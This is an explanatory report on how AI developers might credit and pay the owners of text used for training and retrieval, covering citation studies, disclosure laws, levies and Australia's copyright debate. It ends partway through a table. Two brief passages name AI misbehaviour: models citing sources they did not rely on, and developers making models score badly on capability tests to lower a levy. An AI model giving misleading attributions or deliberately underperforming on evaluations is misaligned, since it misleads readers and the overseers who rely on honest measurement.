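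Once a model has written an answer, a developer can add citations by searching for pages that agree with it. These citations help readers check the answer, but a matching page isn't necessarily where the model learned it. Royalties based on similarity search have the same weakness.

The same thing can happen when a product fetches pages before the model answers. If the model already knows the answer, it may ignore the pages and then cite one that happens to agree. That citation supports the answer but can credit the wrong owner. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) found that up to 57% of the citations in its experiments didn't reflect what the model had relied on.

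### How accurate are the citations?

AI search products have often cited their sources incorrectly. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025), a study from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight products on excerpts from 200 news articles, asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. An ordinary Google search could easily trace the excerpts, but the products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some products linked to copies on other websites instead of the original, and a licensing deal didn't guarantee that a publisher was credited correctly.

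*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) used more typical questions. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading credit, in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, but the large gap between products is hard to explain by bias, since the same people rated all four.

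Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe current products. In 2026, Wührl and colleagues wrote that generated text may still misrepresent the page it cites, and that users have to check every citation or take responsibility for the errors. The gap between products suggests that accuracy depends partly on how much effort a developer puts into it, so a rule setting a minimum standard could help. Such a rule wouldn't bring back many readers, though, because people rarely click on the sources under an AI answer.

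### What creators want from credit

Many creators care about credit for reasons other than traffic. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* reports what 20 writers, artists, designers and programmers wanted if a company trained a model on their work. Almost all wanted the company to ask for their consent. Some thought it should ask again as AI improved, because a permission that seems harmless now could later put them out of work. All wanted payment, although many employees felt their salary was enough while they stayed with the company.

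The interviewees disagreed about credit. Some wanted recognition, but a fiction writer preferred to stay anonymous because nobody would know the name anyway, and several employees thought the credit belonged to their company. Others didn't want their names connected to outputs they couldn't control. One designer said they would be furious if a far-right group generated images from their work. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and a freelancing website, and the average age was 29, so the interviews are better evidence of why people hold these views than of how many do.

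The same paper cites earlier research in which creative workers were willing to give up some pay in return for credit. Their willingness probably depends on the kind of credit. A photographer credited under a magazine picture may get another commission because of it, but wouldn't get one from being among ten million names on a developer's website. Wührl and colleagues argue that a developer can pay people through a blanket licence without tracing any particular answer to its sources, but writers become known as experts only if readers see their names next to their ideas. Some academics might let AI products use their papers for free if the products cited them properly.

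In most countries, creators have a legal right to credit that they keep even after selling their copyright. US copyright law gives them no such general right. French and German law also protect the right to publish anonymously, and the interviews suggest that a credit rule for AI should likewise let people decline credit.

### Licences that require credit

Some owners already require credit instead of money. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow use Creative Commons licences that let anyone reuse the text for free if they credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms. Many programmers release code under licences that require every copy to carry the author's copyright notice.

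These conditions work well when somebody republishes an article, and a retrieval product could meet them because it can identify the article it fetched. They mostly don't apply to training, because a Creative Commons licence applies only where a user would otherwise need permission. If training is fair use in the United States, or falls under the EU's text-and-data-mining exception, the developer doesn't rely on the licence and needn't meet its conditions.

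Even where the licence applies, it requires credit only when somebody shares the work. A developer that keeps its dataset private and sells answers in new words can argue that it hasn't shared the work. A developer that releases a model containing whole memorized articles would find that argument much harder to make.

American courts have given owners limited help so far. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. In 2024, a judge dismissed their claim that Copilot unlawfully removed copyright notices, because they hadn't shown that it produced identical copies of their code. But he let them pursue a claim that the companies had broken the terms of open-source licences.

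A developer could instead publish a general acknowledgement that it trained on Wikipedia. Wührl and colleagues think this might satisfy an owner who offers text for free in return for credit, at least if the model only helps people with their language. It would help Wikipedia much less when a model answers factual questions, because Wikipedia relies on readers who become editors or donors, and few people would find Wikipedia through an acknowledgement in a technical document.

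### Negotiating what counts as use

A novelist, an academic and a travel blogger need different kinds of credit, so Wührl and colleagues don't propose a single rule. They want creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies to negotiate one for each kind of use, such as checking facts or writing fiction. The parties would first work out who has a stake in that use, and then agree on what credit should achieve, which might include payment. Finally, they would choose how a product decides which works to credit. There are three main options:

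- Similarity: The product credits works that resemble the answer. Readers can see the resemblance for themselves, but the model may not have used those works.
- Influence: The product credits the training texts that most affected the answer. These are expensive to identify and may look unrelated to the answer.
- Any use: The developer credits everything it used, whether or not it affected a particular answer. This is cheap if the developer has kept records, but the radio blog would be one entry among millions.

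Hundreds of works might qualify for credit in a single answer. Wührl and colleagues would leave out commonplaces such as "the sky is blue", put the oldest source first, favour works that use the idea in a similar context, and choose at random if too many remained. Putting the oldest source first would stop people from copying the radio blog to collect its credit. But this requires knowing when each page first appeared, and the dates on web pages are often missing or wrong.

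The paper also describes a hypothetical writing assistant that suggests a plot resembling a published story. An alert names the likely source, and the story's author gets a tiny payment because the user has seen the suggestion. If the user presses a button to adopt the idea, or copies some of the text, the author gets a larger payment. The paper notes that this would make the assistant more expensive. If users paid for each idea they adopted, many would probably retype it in their own words instead of pressing the button.

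This framework could help people who have already decided to negotiate, but it gives a developer no reason to start negotiating. Wührl and colleagues' main real-world example is a deal between ProRata, a start-up that answers questions from news articles, and an organisation representing 99% of the Danish news industry. On its website, ProRata promises publishers half of its revenue. The same Danish organisation later sued OpenAI, which has many more users and less need for Danish publishers' goodwill.

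### Attaching terms to files

Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, propose attaching information about origin and licence terms to each work, so that a developer's software can read the terms and pay automatically. A robots.txt file covers only the website it is on, and it has no effect once somebody copies a page elsewhere. Terms inside a file can travel with it. The system would work in three stages:

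1. Authenticity: The creator's software adds a signed record of where the file came from and how people have edited it. Several camera makers and image editors already support a standard for this, called C2PA.
2. Rights: The owner adds a machine-readable licence, for example one that allows training for two years in return for a fee.
3. Compensation: When a developer uses the file, an automated contract pays the owner.

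Many social media platforms strip this information from files that people upload. Balan and colleagues would therefore keep a copy in a registry and look it up using a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content itself. If the code is too short, different files end up with the same one. For a 64-bit code, the chance that at least two of n files share a fingerprint is roughly:

Chance of a shared fingerprint ≈ 1 − e^(−n² ÷ 2⁶⁵)

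With 5 billion files, the chance of a false match is about 50%. A developer that relied on such a match could pay the wrong owner. One international standard for image fingerprints uses codes of this length, and Balan and colleagues say it produces many false matches at global scale. Newer methods use trained neural networks and work better, but they are hard to standardise because they change quickly.

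The proposal suits photographs better than writing. A crawler that saves a blog post as plain text usually discards anything attached to the page, and a paraphrase of the post won't have the same fingerprint. Balan and colleagues found that none of the existing systems they reviewed fully covers all three stages, and that there is a lack of trials under real business conditions. The licence also doesn't prevent copying, so it binds a developer only if the law requires permission.

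### Disclosure in the European Union

A link under an AI answer shows the reader the source, but it doesn't tell the source's owner about the answer, and it reveals nothing about training. The EU's AI Act deals with training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A developer has to give:

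- the kinds of data it used and their approximate size;
- the names of large public datasets;
- the names of its crawlers and when they collected data;
- the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer);
- whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data;
- what it did to respect opt-outs.

The template doesn't require developers to list individual pages or works, name the other 90% of domains, or report how much they took from each domain. For most private datasets, a general description is enough. The template also covers only training, so a newspaper can't use it to find out how often a chatbot retrieves its articles.

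The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from its legal affairs committee, asks the European Commission for much more, though its requests are not law. Developers would have to list every copyrighted item they use and keep records of crawling for retrieval. If a developer didn't fully comply, courts would presume that it had used an owner's work unless the developer proved otherwise.

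Copyright covers almost everything that people write online, so a full list could have billions of entries. Even so, ten billion web addresses of 100 characters each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and crawlers can record the addresses as they go. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than size, and the report is inconsistent about it. It states in one passage that information about third-party content is not a trade secret, but in another it calls on the Commission to take account of trade secrets. The report also suggests that the EU's intellectual property office could notify owners. This would help because an owner could learn about the use of its own work without the developer's rivals seeing the whole list.

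The presumption of use would also remove a perverse incentive for secrecy, because courts would presume use whenever a developer failed to disclose its training data. At present, a developer that publishes its entire dataset is easy to sue, while one that discloses as little as possible is much safer.

### Disclosure in the United States

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe the data used to train generative AI systems offered to the public. They must say where the data came from, when they collected it and whether it includes copyrighted material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) says the law seems to apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model as well as to large developers.

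California's AB 2013 requires only a "high-level" summary of training data and doesn't define "high-level". It also has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that avoided details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law may still serve its stated aim, which Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) describes as helping consumers compare AI systems, because consumers may not need a list of works to do that.

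Even this modest duty is under challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, but in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse that decision, and the court hadn't published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

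Two bills in Congress would give owners more. The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let owners get a subpoena from a court clerk if they believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work. The developer would have to hand over copies or records that identify the owner's works in its training data. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied them. The bill doesn't require owners to have registered their works, so the radio blogger could use it. But owners couldn't share what they received without permission, which would make it harder for them to compare their findings. A collective could partly get around this by requesting records on its members' behalf.

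The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, would instead make developers file a notice at least 30 days before they release a new model or use it commercially. The notice, available in a public database, would summarise each registered work in the training data, so unregistered blog posts wouldn't appear. Owners could sue a developer that filed no notice, but the penalties of at least $5,000 per failure would go to the Copyright Office.

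The bill also caps these penalties at $2.5 million per developer per year. If a developer concealed its use of the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, and a court counted each book as a separate failure, the cap would reduce the penalty from at least $2.4 billion to $2.5 million, or about $5 per book. A large company could treat that as a routine expense. It would worry more about the court's power to order it to stop using a work until it filed the notice.

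*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that Congress hadn't passed either bill by late November 2026. Both will lapse in January unless they pass before then. The White House wants Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts. A disclosure law wouldn't settle that question, so supporters could reintroduce the bills without directly contradicting the White House.

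### What an owner can do with a list of domains

Supporters of disclosure often present it as a step towards payment. The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office, argues that owners have no reliable way to confirm that a developer used their work. Welch, the bill's main sponsor, said that owners should be able to find out whether their work was used and "should get compensated" if it was, according to PYMNTS. The European Parliament report calls full transparency a prerequisite for a licensing market.

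A list like the EU's would help some owners. If the radio blog's domain appeared on it, the blogger would know which developer to approach for a licence. The blogger could also compare the collection dates with the date of any opt-out and complain if the developer seemed to have ignored it. A collective could count how many of its members' sites were on the list and use the number in negotiations.

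If the blog didn't appear on the list, the blogger would learn very little. A developer that scraped 20 million domains has to list only 2 million, so the blog might have been scraped but too small to be listed. Small specialised sites, which can be the hardest to replace, are the most likely to be missing.

A domain also belongs to whoever runs the website, not to the people who write for it. Someone who posted on Reddit would see "reddit.com" on the list and still not know whether the developer had used their posts. If somebody had copied the radio blog to a forum, the list would name the forum. A novelist whose book came from a pirate library would, at most, find the library's domain on the list.

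The Anthropic settlement shows that a list of works can be much more useful to content owners than a list of sources. Authors and publishers could search a database of the titles the settlement covered, and they claimed most of them. They couldn't have learned that they were owed money from a list of the pirate sites Anthropic had used. But the database led to payment only because there was already a settlement, and even a complete list of works doesn't create a right to payment on its own.

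Disclosure can still raise the price of a licence by making a lawsuit more likely. In the earlier example of the electronics archive, using the reports without a licence had an expected cost of $35 million or $8 million if the publisher was certain to find out. If the publisher has only a 20% chance of finding out, those costs fall to a fifth. The table shows the most the developer would then pay for a licence. That amount can't exceed the $20 million it would lose by doing without the archive.

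| Developer's chance of losing in court | Publisher has a 20% chance of finding out | Publisher is certain to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $1.6 million | $8 million |

Full disclosure makes the licence worth several times more in both cases. But if higher courts decide that training on such reports is fair use, a lawsuit will no longer be a serious threat. The publisher will know that the developer used its reports but will have no legal claim to payment for the training.

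## Should the law set the payment?

Even if courts decide that training is fair use, a legislature can still get owners paid in one of two ways. It can give owners a right to refuse and let them negotiate a price, or it can allow the training and make developers pay a rate that owners don't control. A publisher with a valuable archive will usually do better by negotiating. The radio blogger has nothing to bargain with, so a legally required payment may be the only one available.

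Legal scholars have designed schemes of both kinds. The schemes differ in what triggers the payment, who pays, who sets the rate, who gets the money and whether an owner can refuse.

### A new right over training

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, by Pasquale, Malone and Ting, proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training. An owner's claim would no longer depend on how a court applied fair use. In the earlier electronics archive example, the most a developer would pay could rise from $8 million to $20 million, because a developer without a licence would expect to lose in court.

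All three scholars expect markets to share the revenue reasonably fairly, because models can learn from many sources. Competition between sources should stop any one owner from charging an extortionate price. But it also pushes the price of replaceable text towards zero, so small owners like the radio blogger would still need a collective licence. A collective would have much more bargaining power if developers couldn't plead fair use.

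### An opt-out combined with a levy

A year earlier, Pasquale had favoured a different scheme. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, proposed a narrow right to opt out, together with a levy that would pay everybody who neither opted out nor signed a licence. The opt-out would work like this:

1. An owner finds an AI output that copies a work or closely resembles it, and sends the developer a notice with the evidence.
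2. The developer either contests the notice and explains why, or acts on it promptly. It can remove the work from its datasets, filter the model's outputs or try to make the model "unlearn" the work.
3. A developer that ignores a valid notice pays a penalty.

Removing a work may require retraining a model, so owners would have one deadline a year to object. A notice would also cost far less than a lawsuit. Pasquale and Sun cite an average of $278,000 for taking a US copyright case to appeal.

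The main weakness of this opt-out is that an owner must first document an infringing output. J. K. Rowling's publishers could easily do that, but the radio blogger couldn't, because the model never quotes the blog. If a developer trained its model to paraphrase instead of quoting, many other owners would have nothing to document either. Pasquale and Sun worry that a broader opt-out would make models worse, for example if *The New York Times* left and less careful outlets filled the gap. That is a good reason to offer the *Times* money, but a much weaker reason to deny the blogger any way of refusing, since the developer would hardly notice the loss of one blog.

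The levy would apply to the largest AI companies first. Pasquale and Sun list several possible triggers: using particular datasets, training a model, giving users a certain number of answers, or selling subscriptions. The rate could also be a percentage of what a company spends or earns. They leave how to divide the money to later research, but note that paying the same amount for every work in a category would be easiest to administer.

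They also argue that a levy would be justified even if nobody could divide it fairly and most owners received little. They compare it to class actions, where some scholars think it matters more that a wrongdoer loses its gains than who receives them. This argument holds only if developers have done something wrong. If training on published text is no worse than reading it, deterrence is not a reason to charge for it, though a legislature might have other good reasons.

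### Charging for training or for output

Two European proposals would also require payment without a negotiation with each owner. *The Forgotten Creator* (2024), by the legal scholars Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, proposes letting developers train on protected works and giving creators a right to be paid in return. The money would go to the people who made the works, even where a publisher holds the copyright. *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), by the Amsterdam copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, proposes charging for output instead. Companies would pay a lump sum if they offer systems whose output can replace human work, and collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds for human creators.

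| Design | Trigger | Who pays | Who sets the rate | Who receives | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Training on a work | Developer | Owner and developer, by bargaining | Copyright owner | Yes |
| Pasquale and Sun's levy | Training, answers, sales or another measure | Developers, largest first | Legislators or expert officials | Owners whose works developers used without a licence | Only after documenting an infringing output |
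| Geiger and Iaia's right | Training on protected works | Developer | Creators and developers collectively | Creators | No |
| Senftleben's levy | Offering a system whose output can replace human work | Company offering the system | Legislators | Funds for human creators | The levy doesn't affect this |

To collect a charge on training, the authorities have to find out what a developer trained on. The developer knows this but has a reason to understate it. A charge on output requires only a count of sales, users or answers. Sales are the easiest of these to check, because companies already report them for tax.

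A charge on output is also harder to avoid by moving than a charge on training. Suppose a country charges developers $20 million to train a model there and its neighbour charges nothing. A developer can train in the neighbouring country and sell subscriptions in both. A learnright has the same weakness, because it applies only in countries that have enacted it. Now suppose the country instead charges 2% of developers' sales to its residents. A developer with $1 billion a year in such sales owes $20 million a year wherever it trained its models, and can avoid the charge only by giving up those sales.

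The disadvantage is that a charge on output also falls on companies that owe content owners nothing. A developer that trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text would pay the same 2% as one that scraped the web. A legislature could fix much of this by letting developers deduct what they spend on licences, which would also encourage licensing.

Restricting the charge to output that competes with human writing is harder. A company that uses a chatbot to sort invoices takes no readers from writers, but its staff can use the same subscription to read summaries of the news. A charge set as a percentage of revenue would also raise nothing from a free chatbot. If a model is bundled with office software, someone would have to decide how much of the price is for AI. Charging for each answer would avoid this problem, but the charge would be the same for a one-word reply as for a 20-page report.

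Small countries may also struggle to enforce a charge that falls mostly on American companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped a 3% tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy on AI revenue could provoke a similar response.

### Setting the rate

Pasquale and Sun's main American precedent is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put a levy on digital recorders because buyers were likely to copy music with them. The levy was 2% of a recorder's wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8. The levy on blank tapes and discs was 3%. The money went to artists, publishers and others in the music industry.

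This levy was easy to calculate, but it covered specialised recorders and soon missed most copying, because people began to copy music with ordinary computers. In 1999 a US appeals court held that the Act didn't cover an early MP3 player. A levy on a particular way of training models could become obsolete just as quickly, which is another reason to prefer revenue as the base.

For AI, Pasquale and Sun suggest comparing text with developers' other two essential inputs, skilled staff and computers. Policymakers might conclude that the text as a whole is worth at least as much as either. Taken literally, this would mean that a developer that spent $2 billion on staff and $10 billion on computers would owe owners at least $10 billion. The comparison also has the same flaw as the argument that writers deserve a share because their text is a necessary input. Spending on chips depends on what chipmakers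 can charge, so the levy would rise with the price of chips even if the developer used the same text.

Koboldt has proposed a levy based on a model's capability. It would cover free and bundled products because it wouldn't depend on sales, and a more capable model can probably replace more human work. But models also become more capable through better chips and training methods, which don't come from writers' work. The levy would rise when a model got better at mathematics, for example, even though this takes no readers from newspapers. The authorities would also have to choose the tests, and developers would have a reason to make their models score badly.

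A tribunal can instead set the rate after hearing evidence from both sides, as the US Copyright Royalty Board does for songs. Its best evidence would usually be what developers pay in voluntary deals for similar text. If a statutory scheme replaced those deals, the tribunal would have to rely on increasingly old prices. A legislature that wants fair rates therefore has a reason to preserve some voluntary licensing.

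### India, Brazil and the European Parliament

Governments disagree on whether owners should be able to refuse to let developers train on their work. In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any protected work they had lawful access to, and owners couldn't refuse. Once a developer made money from a model, it would owe a share of the revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body made up of owners' organisations would collect and distribute the royalties.

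This plan would help start-ups, which would owe nothing until they had paying customers. It would also cover owners who don't belong to an organisation, if they registered their works. The radio blogger could therefore get paid without negotiating, but would have to fill in a form for what might be a very small sum. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for a data-mining exception with an opt-out. The working paper is a consultation document, and the mandatory licence would require changing India's Copyright Act.

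Brazil's AI bill is closer to a learnright. In the version the Senate passed in December 2024, owners may forbid commercial developers to use their works, and developers that do use them must pay. Owners can negotiate alone or collectively, and the price must take account of the developer's size and the effect on competition. Libraries, museums and research institutions may mine works for non-commercial purposes without paying. The Chamber of Deputies must also approve the bill before it can become law.

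The European Parliament adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026, following the report in which its committee asked for complete lists of training works. Parliament called for fair payment and asked the European Commission to consider payment for past use too. It rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee, and favoured voluntary collective licences for each sector. The resolution isn't binding, and EU legislation would have to start with a proposal from the Commission.

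### Australia's search for a compromise

Australia has considered most of these options in little more than a year. It has no broad equivalent of fair use, so a developer that trains there on protected text without permission will usually infringe copyright. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of an exception for text and data mining. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out, and her department instead asked an advisory group of owners, developers and academics to consider paid licensing.

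According to AIIA (2025), a technology industry association, the government's consultation paper had three options: keep voluntary licensing, create a statutory licence or create an extended collective licence. Milicevic and Giles (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, explain how these would differ. Australia already has statutory licences, including one that lets schools and universities copy texts. Owners can't opt out of a statutory licence. The user pays a collecting society at a rate the two sides agree on, and if they can't agree, the Copyright Tribunal can set it. An extended collective licence also covers owners who haven't joined the collecting society, but it can let them withdraw.

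AI companies offered money in return for easier access. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reports that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of funds if it could make overall deals with owners through a simple system. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) describes opposition to the idea. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reports that Anthropic also linked a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, which one politician called a "dirty deal".

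On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to side with the owners. He said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including "control of the price and value of their work", and that anything less was theft. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* points out that the government was still considering a statutory licence at the time. Such a licence is hard to reconcile with his statement, because it can let a tribunal set the price and the artist can't refuse.

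Two months later, an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled confidential consultation documents containing two further proposals, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). Under one, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner hadn't digitally protected. Under the other, a form of extended collective licence, developers would sign deals with collecting societies and other owners' organisations, which would also license the work of non-members in the same industry. Under this proposal too, creators could opt out only by digitally protecting their work.

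Owners also objected to a reported proposal for a safe harbour, which would have protected developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund. The table compares the four schemes that would have changed the law.

| Option | Trigger | Who pays | Who sets the rate | Who receives | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Using protected works for training | Developer | The two sides, or the Copyright Tribunal | Owners, through a collecting society | No |
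| Extended collective licence | Signing with an owners' organisation | Developer | The organisation and the developer | Members and non-members | Yes, by opting out |
| Safe harbour after enough deals | Signing enough deals | Developer | Each company that signs | Companies that sign | Only by digitally protecting the work |
| Safe harbour for paying into a fund | Paying into the fund | Developer | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

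People who rarely agree opposed the proposals. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called them a data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on", and the Greens accused the government of appeasing technology companies. In October, News/Media Alliance (2026) published a letter to Albanese from owners' groups in several countries. In November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members range from illustrators to film companies, sent him another.

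In its final report on AI, delivered on 24 November, a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators and owners to get paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. The opposition supported finding a new way to pay artists, while the music industry still opposed changing the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music licensing body APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

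Both could welcome the report partly because it left the hard choice unresolved. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that the committee didn't explain how payment would work, and that it wanted Australia both to strengthen copyright and to attract AI investment. Meanwhile, Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal observes that a payment scheme would allow training if the developer pays, while a class action would claim that training shouldn't have happened without consent. In early December 2026 the government was still consulting, and expected to have draft legislation early in 2027.

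### Control, prices and voluntary deals

The owners' groups mainly complain that schemes like these take away owners' control, lower the price of their work and destroy the market for voluntary licences. All three are strong objections to the safe harbour for signing enough deals. Suppose 100 companies hold most of a country's books, news and music, and a developer may train on everything unprotected once it has signed with 20 of them. The developer can start with the companies that ask for the least. If a company holds out for a good price, the developer may reach 20 without it, so every company has a reason to accept a low offer early. The other 80 companies and the radio blogger get nothing.

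A minimum price, or a rule that the deals must cover a large share of works, would reduce this problem. Even then, the income might not last. In 2021 Australia passed a law that let the government force platforms into arbitration with news publishers. Google and Meta signed many deals, and the government never had to use the power. In 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its deals.

The complaint about control applies fully to a statutory licence, because owners can't refuse one, as the Copyright Agency, an Australian collecting society, notes in its *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025). Many writers object to training as such, so payment wouldn't satisfy them. An extended collective licence respects their wishes if opting out is easy and developers honour opt-outs. But digitally protecting a text isn't easy for somebody who posts on a platform or whose work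 others have already copied. A public register of works that owners want to withdraw would be fairer, though the letter News/Media Alliance published also objects to registers as burdensome.

Few owners change a default setting to refuse training, so an extended licence would cover nearly all of them, whether or not they agreed. Large publishers that can get better terms alone are the most likely to withdraw, and if many did, the licence would be worth less to developers.

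Suppose the publisher of the electronics archive could sell a training licence for $15 million, but a statutory licence would bring it only $1 million. No developer would pay $15 million for permission it could get by law for $1 million, so the publisher would earn $14 million less. The radio blogger, who could never have sold a licence, would gain a small payment. Owners with bargaining power are therefore probably right that a statutory licence would lower their income, and supporters of statutory licensing are also right that voluntary deals leave most creators out.

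Small owners have had little access to AI licensing, although the Digital Creators Coalition calls the Australian proposals a solution to a "non-existent problem". Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supports extended licensing because it would "level up access to licensing", particularly for smaller owners. Collecting societies would run such schemes and so have an interest in them, but they are right about the lack of access.

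An extended licence would work less well for the web than for film or television, where a few organisations in each industry can fairly claim to represent most owners. No organisation represents people who blog about radios, and a society of novelists would have little idea what those bloggers' posts were worth and little reason to bargain hard for them. A government that extended a licence to bloggers would have to decide who represents them, and might have to create the organisation itself.

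The claim that voluntary licensing would disappear is too broad. A statutory licence for training would leave little reason to sign training deals, but a product that retrieves today's news would still need access to paywalled pages and permission to display extracts. Deals increasingly cover retrieval but not training, so a law about training alone would leave much of the market intact. In its letter, the News/Media Alliance also overstates the contrast with the United States. It says the US doesn't allow unfettered use without negotiation, but American courts haven't settled that question.

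The Digital Creators Coalition adds that the proposals would violate Australia's treaty obligations. The most important treaty is probably the Berne Convention, which allows exceptions to authors' control over copying only in certain special cases, and only if they don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Australia already has statutory licences for schools, so the objection can't be to statutory licences in general. But a licence that covers almost every work and every commercial developer is much harder to call a special case, and the more training licences owners sell, the easier it is to argue that licensing is part of normal exploitation. Payment helps the government's case because it reduces the harm to authors.

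Berne also forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. Owners can argue that a duty to protect a work digitally is such a formality. The same argument applies to Europe's opt-out, so Australia wouldn't be alone in having to answer it.

### Would charges drive developers away?

Developers say that copyright restrictions and charges deter investment. According to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that Australia would have to change its copyright law before the company considered training models there. Anthropic took a milder position, as Hamilton Locke describes it. It hadn't asked for an exemption from copyright, but said that it couldn't efficiently find the many smaller owners and license their work. That complaint is fair, and an extended licence would largely resolve it.

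Copyright law so far seems to affect where developers train models more than whether they build data centres, which supports only a narrow version of the argument about investment. Anthropic agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland although the law had not changed, and OpenAI had signed an Australian data centre deal the year before. Information Age reports that Anthropic is expected to run its models in Queensland but not train them there unless the law changes. However, the companies may have invested partly because they expected the law to change.

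Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, accuses AI companies of pressing governments to give up payment "one country at a time". Even if the companies don't coordinate, governments that compete for data centres have a reason to undercut one another. If Australia charges $20 million for training and New Zealand charges $10 million, a developer may choose New Zealand, and Australia may then cut its charge to $5 million, leaving owners in both countries with very little.

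This is a serious objection to charges on training but a weak one to charges on output. A developer that owes 2% of its Australian sales saves nothing by training in Singapore. It might raise its prices in Australia or delay new products there, but the charge would give it no reason to move its data centres. The Australian committee's recommendation covers companies that train language models in Australia. If Parliament followed that wording, a developer could train abroad, keep selling to Australians and owe nothing.

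### Taxing AI to pay for new writing

A government could also tax AI companies and spend the money on writing, without determining whose work went into which model. Senftleben's levy comes close to this, since the money goes into funds for creators and nobody has to trace individual works. France already has a similar levy on devices used for private copying, and a quarter of the money supports cultural projects and training for artists.

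This approach avoids most of the problems of measuring contributions, because nobody has to disclose a dataset, detect copies or calculate a Shapley value. It can also help people and publications that payments for training would miss, such as a displaced illustrator whose pictures were never in a dataset, or a local newspaper that chatbots rarely use.

Somebody has to choose the recipients, however, which is especially dangerous for journalism. A newspaper that depends on a government grant may hesitate to investigate the minister who approves it. An independent board can reduce this risk, though ministers may still appoint its members or cut its budget. In 2003 the economist Dean Baker proposed giving each adult a voucher to spend on creators of their choice, so that officials would not make the decision. Vouchers would probably favour famous people, and would need safeguards against creators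 paying friends to nominate them.

Owners also have reason to object that a general tax treats writing as something the public should support, not as something that developers have taken. A novelist whose book is in a training dataset would have no better claim to the money than one whose book isn't, and a government could later spend the proceeds on something else, such as roads. Nor does a tax settle the question of consent. It is a poor substitute for a royalty as a way to pay people for past use of their work. But if the aim is to keep people writing, the government can direct the money to work that readers need and that might not otherwise get written.

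## Would payment keep people creating?

A payment scheme could compensate writers for past use without encouraging new work. To encourage new work, it has to pay enough to change somebody's decision about the next book or article, and it can't cost writers more in lost sales than it pays them. Hardly anyone has measured these effects, so most of the evidence comes from economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

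### How much would each work earn?

If every work gets an equal share of a levy on revenue, the payment is easy to calculate:

Payment per work = rate × revenue ÷ number of works

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported. At 1% of revenue, it would owe $500 million a year. The table compares the payment for one work with the income of an author whose only book earns $100 a month.

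| Works sharing the money | Payment per work per year | Increase in the author's income |
|---|---|---|
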